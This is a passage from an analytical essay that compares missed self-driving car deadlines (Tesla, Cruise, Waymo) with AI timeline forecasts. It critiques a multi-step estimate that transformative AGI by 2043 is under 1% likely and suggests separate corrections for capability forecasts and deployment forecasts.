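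In January, Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026) reported that the same judges had refused to rehear the case. Other suits continue. In March, Tesla asked the Ninth Circuit to stop buyers from suing as a group over its "self-driving" claims, according to Mealey's *Tesla Says Certified Class Did Not Prove Members Saw 'Self-Driving' Claim* (2026). In April, it asked a court to dismiss a newer investor suit, saying it had already defeated "nearly identical allegations" (Ruscoe, 2026, in *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals*). General Motors faced a similar investor suit over Cruise. Law360's *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026) cites the March 2025 ruling in that case as an example of technical jargon counting against a company.

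None of this makes Musk's dates reasonable. The judges in the investor suit decided that the complaint was too weak to go to trial, so nobody tested the forecasts. The judges considered whether Musk believed what he said, but an auditor has to check whether it came true, because a sincere forecaster can be badly calibrated. The rulings do show that a chief executive in the US can miss many dates with few legal consequences if the company prints warnings next to them.

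Heads of AI companies have the same incentives and the same legal protection, so an auditor should give their dates less weight than those of people with nothing to sell. Independent forecasters also have some incentive to give early dates, because early dates attract attention. But incentives can't be the main reason AI dates are early, since surveyed researchers moved theirs 13 years earlier in a single year though they had nothing to gain by it.

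### Regulation and accidents

Regulators didn't cause most of the missed deadlines, although Musk often made his forecasts subject to their approval. Arizona let companies run cars with no driver well before Waymo opened its service to the public there in October 2020, and no other company was ready to do the same. Texas passed a permissive law in 2017, but Tesla didn't carry passengers there without a monitor until January 2026.

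Accidents did more damage, and Cruise is the clearest case. Investors had valued the company at $30 billion, and it had about 400 cars in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in the city and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The department called the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of leaving the dragging out of its first account, which Cruise disputed. Two days later, Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November.

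A year later, Cruise admitted filing a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

The accident ended Cruise's service, but Waymo kept its permits and opened to everyone in San Francisco eight months after Cruise's suspension. Cruise might have survived the crash if it had been candid about it, though GM might have given up anyway because of the cost. A forecast about one company should therefore allow more for a sudden exit than a forecast about the first company to succeed, because a competitor can carry on.

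The same reasoning applies to AI if regulators act against one developer at a time. It fails if governments slow down every developer at once, which nobody did to self-driving cars. The AI Futures Project assumes no such slowdown in its newest dates, so anyone who plans around them has to add that risk separately. Karpathy also expects softer obstacles to recur, such as insurance, lawsuits and public hostility. People have disabled Waymos by putting traffic cones on them, and he asks what the AI equivalent will be.

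### Ten steps to 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders turned the difficulty of self-driving into part of a numerical argument. Their 2023 paper breaks the arrival of "transformative AGI" by 2043 into ten steps. They estimate the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded, and multiply:

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
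| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 for an hour of human-level work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
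| A pandemic doesn't | 90% | 0.4% |
| A severe depression doesn't | 95% | 0.4% |

The event they forecast is very demanding because it requires AI to do nearly everything people do for pay, including physical work, at or below the cost of human labor. A superhuman AI that was too expensive would not count, nor would a cheap one with large gaps in its abilities.

The paper uses driving mainly as evidence for its first two steps. One of its authors explained how in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a discussion of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. He gave the first step only a 60% chance because 20 years is not long, because "much easier problems are taking longer", and because AI scientists have often been overconfident. On the second step, he wrote that self-driving systems were learning more slowly than human teenagers despite enormous investment. A program can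 master the board game Go quickly because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and determine who won. No simulation of a street is perfect, and finding out whether a maneuver causes a crash is expensive because companies have to pay for fleets and human supervisors.

Critics objected to multiplying the probabilities, because people find it hard to take full account of earlier successes when they estimate later stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's method gave Trump a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 75%. Passing four stages was strong evidence that Silver had misjudged Trump. Silver's probabilities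 for the last two should have been higher from the start, because they applied only if Trump had passed the first four.

For AI, the objection is that the steps share causes. If the world has found the algorithms and made them learn quickly, AI research probably went very well, so running costs have likely fallen and investors are likely paying for chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had anticipated this. Elsewhere in the *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* discussion, they agree that these factors are "massively correlated" but reply that their 46% for chips already accounts for the correlation. They would have put it much lower without assuming the earlier steps had succeeded.

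That answers the charge that they ignored the links, but it can't show that they adjusted enough. Their result is the same as ten steps of about 58% each. According to Arbital, people tend to choose middling probabilities, so a longer list of steps produces a smaller answer whatever the subject. Ten steps of 80% would give 11%, and ten of 90% would give 35%. Few people could confidently say whether such a conditional probability should be 58% or 80%, yet using 80% for all ten steps makes the final answer about 27 times larger.

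A long critique in the forum discussion objects instead that not all the steps are necessary. Better algorithms can make up for scarce chips, and cheap chips can make up for wasteful algorithms. The critic compares the method to estimating the chance that five random quantities add up to an above-average total. That chance is one in two, but requiring each quantity to be above average gives one in 32. The authors reply that they avoid this mistake by multiplying conditional probabilities, but an unnecessary requirement lowers the product even when every probability is conditional.

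The list is also lopsided, because half its items are disasters that could derail AI and none could speed it up. Another reader suggested three events that could: a race between countries, a scientific breakthrough by an expensive early AGI, and an investment boom. If each has a 5% chance of putting AI back on track by 2043, the total rises from 0.4% to about 14%. If each has a 1% chance, it rises to about 3%. The authors accepted that including such events would give much higher numbers.

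Events since 2023 have weakened the part of the argument that depends on driving. Waymo added nine cities in the first eight months of 2026, so its system no longer needs years of learning for each new place. AI has solved mathematical problems that researchers expected to take it decades, which makes the 60% estimate for algorithms look low. Patel said in October 2025 that the current construction boom would increase the world's AI computing power tenfold within a year or two. But raising the estimates for those three steps alone doesn't change the conclusion much. With 90% for algorithms, 70% for learning and 80% for chips, the product is still only 1.8%, because of the 16% for running costs and the 60% for robots.

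The argument therefore depends mostly on a cost estimate that uses no evidence from driving. The forum critic was also most skeptical of this step. He thought it implied that matching human vision should take millions of times more computing power than anyone had ever used, although AI already matched people on many visual tasks. The authors denied holding some of the views about the brain that he attributed to them, but they stood by the estimate.

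Given the evidence as of 2026, 0.4% is much too low a probability for AI transforming the economy by 2043. AI could do that without meeting their definition, for instance by doing most office work and research while people still do physical work such as bricklaying. Karpathy guesses that 10% to 20% of the economy is work a person could do from home, which would be worth trillions of dollars a year in the US alone. Their paper is most persuasive about physical work, where driving is also the most relevant example.

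### Why AI could move faster than cars did

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use a comparison with Go to argue against fast progress, but the same comparison supports fast progress in computer code and mathematics, which are more like Go than like driving. A program can run code against tests, and a proof checker can accept or reject a proof, at almost no cost and with nobody at risk. An AI with only a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 independent attempts, and the checker rejects the failures. A car gets only one attempt at each left turn. This is probably one reason forecasters expected progress too late in mathematics and too early in driving.

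The advantage is smaller for work without a reliable checker. The author who defended the paper on the forum said he struggled to imagine an AI becoming the world's best swimming instructor by practicing on thousands of children at once. Patel, who is generally more bullish than Karpathy, has found it hard to get good results from language models even on text-only tasks, such as choosing clips from a transcript.

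Patel also argued that self-driving took so long partly because engineers had to build basic perception and common sense, which new AI models get from their general training. Using such a model in a new occupation might then be like taking a working robotaxi to another city. Karpathy only partly agreed, because in October 2025 he still thought the models made too many mistakes and had too many gaps. Separately, he conceded that anything purely digital is far easier to change than the physical world. A robotaxi company has to buy another car to serve one more passenger at a time, but a digital service only needs more computing time to add a user.

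The largest difference is that a better AI can do AI research, whereas a better self-driving car doesn't help engineers build the next one. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers the effect of automated research among the most important questions in forecasting AGI, because it would "radically shorten timelines". If AI makes research 1.7 times as fast, as the AI Futures Project estimated in November 2026, a date that assumed the old speed has a slip rate of −0.7, and five years of remaining work takes just under three years.

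Karpathy doubts that this will change the overall picture. He says engineers have always used their latest tools, such as compilers and search engines, to build the next ones, and he expects economic growth to stay at its usual 2% or so. Patel replied that those tools helped workers, while a true AGI would be a worker, and the world could have billions of them. The November estimate supports Patel's view on research, where AI seems to be doing more than earlier tools did. It isn't evidence about economic growth, which depends on how quickly the rest of the economy adopts AI.

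### Different corrections for capability and deployment

*Capability* is what a system can do somewhere, and *deployment* is how widely people use it. Driving forecasts often didn't distinguish them, although deployment has been delayed much longer than capability. Driverless taxis reached the public in one district three years after Brin's deadline, but they are still far from carrying most of Lyft's passengers, which its president had forecast for 2021. Waymo had said its Jaguar fleet could provide a million trips a day. In October 2026, Waymo was providing about 7% of that number.

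The slipped deadlines for driving are no reason to add years to a forecast of AI capability in a field where trials are cheap and answers can be checked. AI forecasts in such fields have tended to be too cautious, so it makes more sense to widen the range in both directions and leave the median alone. Where one failure can do serious harm and the output is expensive to check, the forecaster should count how many more nines of reliability the system needs (going from 99% to 99.9% adds one) and allow at least a year for each. Robots and other machines that learn in the physical world are the closest match for cars, and for them doubling the forecast time, roughly, is a fair starting point.

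Deployment forecasts in most fields should be corrected, but only for the time between capability and wide use. Karpathy expects AI to take over even simple occupations, such as call center work, gradually, handling perhaps 80% of the volume while people supervise and handle the rest. Patel notes that the last 1% of a job can hold up the other 99%, as the need for an employee in the front seat did in early robotaxis. Software spreads faster than cars, so doubling the gap between capability and wide use is probably too much for a coding tool and too little for anything that needs new machines, a license or an insurer.

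Suppose a forecaster says in December 2026 that AI will be able to do an accountant's work by the end of 2028 and will be doing most accounting by the end of 2030. Someone auditing the forecast could keep the 2028 median if software can check the accounts, and double the two-year gap between capability and widespread use, which would move the second date to the end of 2032. The forecaster should also keep some probability on the capability arriving much later. If it slipped as badly as Musk's forecast of complete autonomy already has, it would arrive at the end of 2037.
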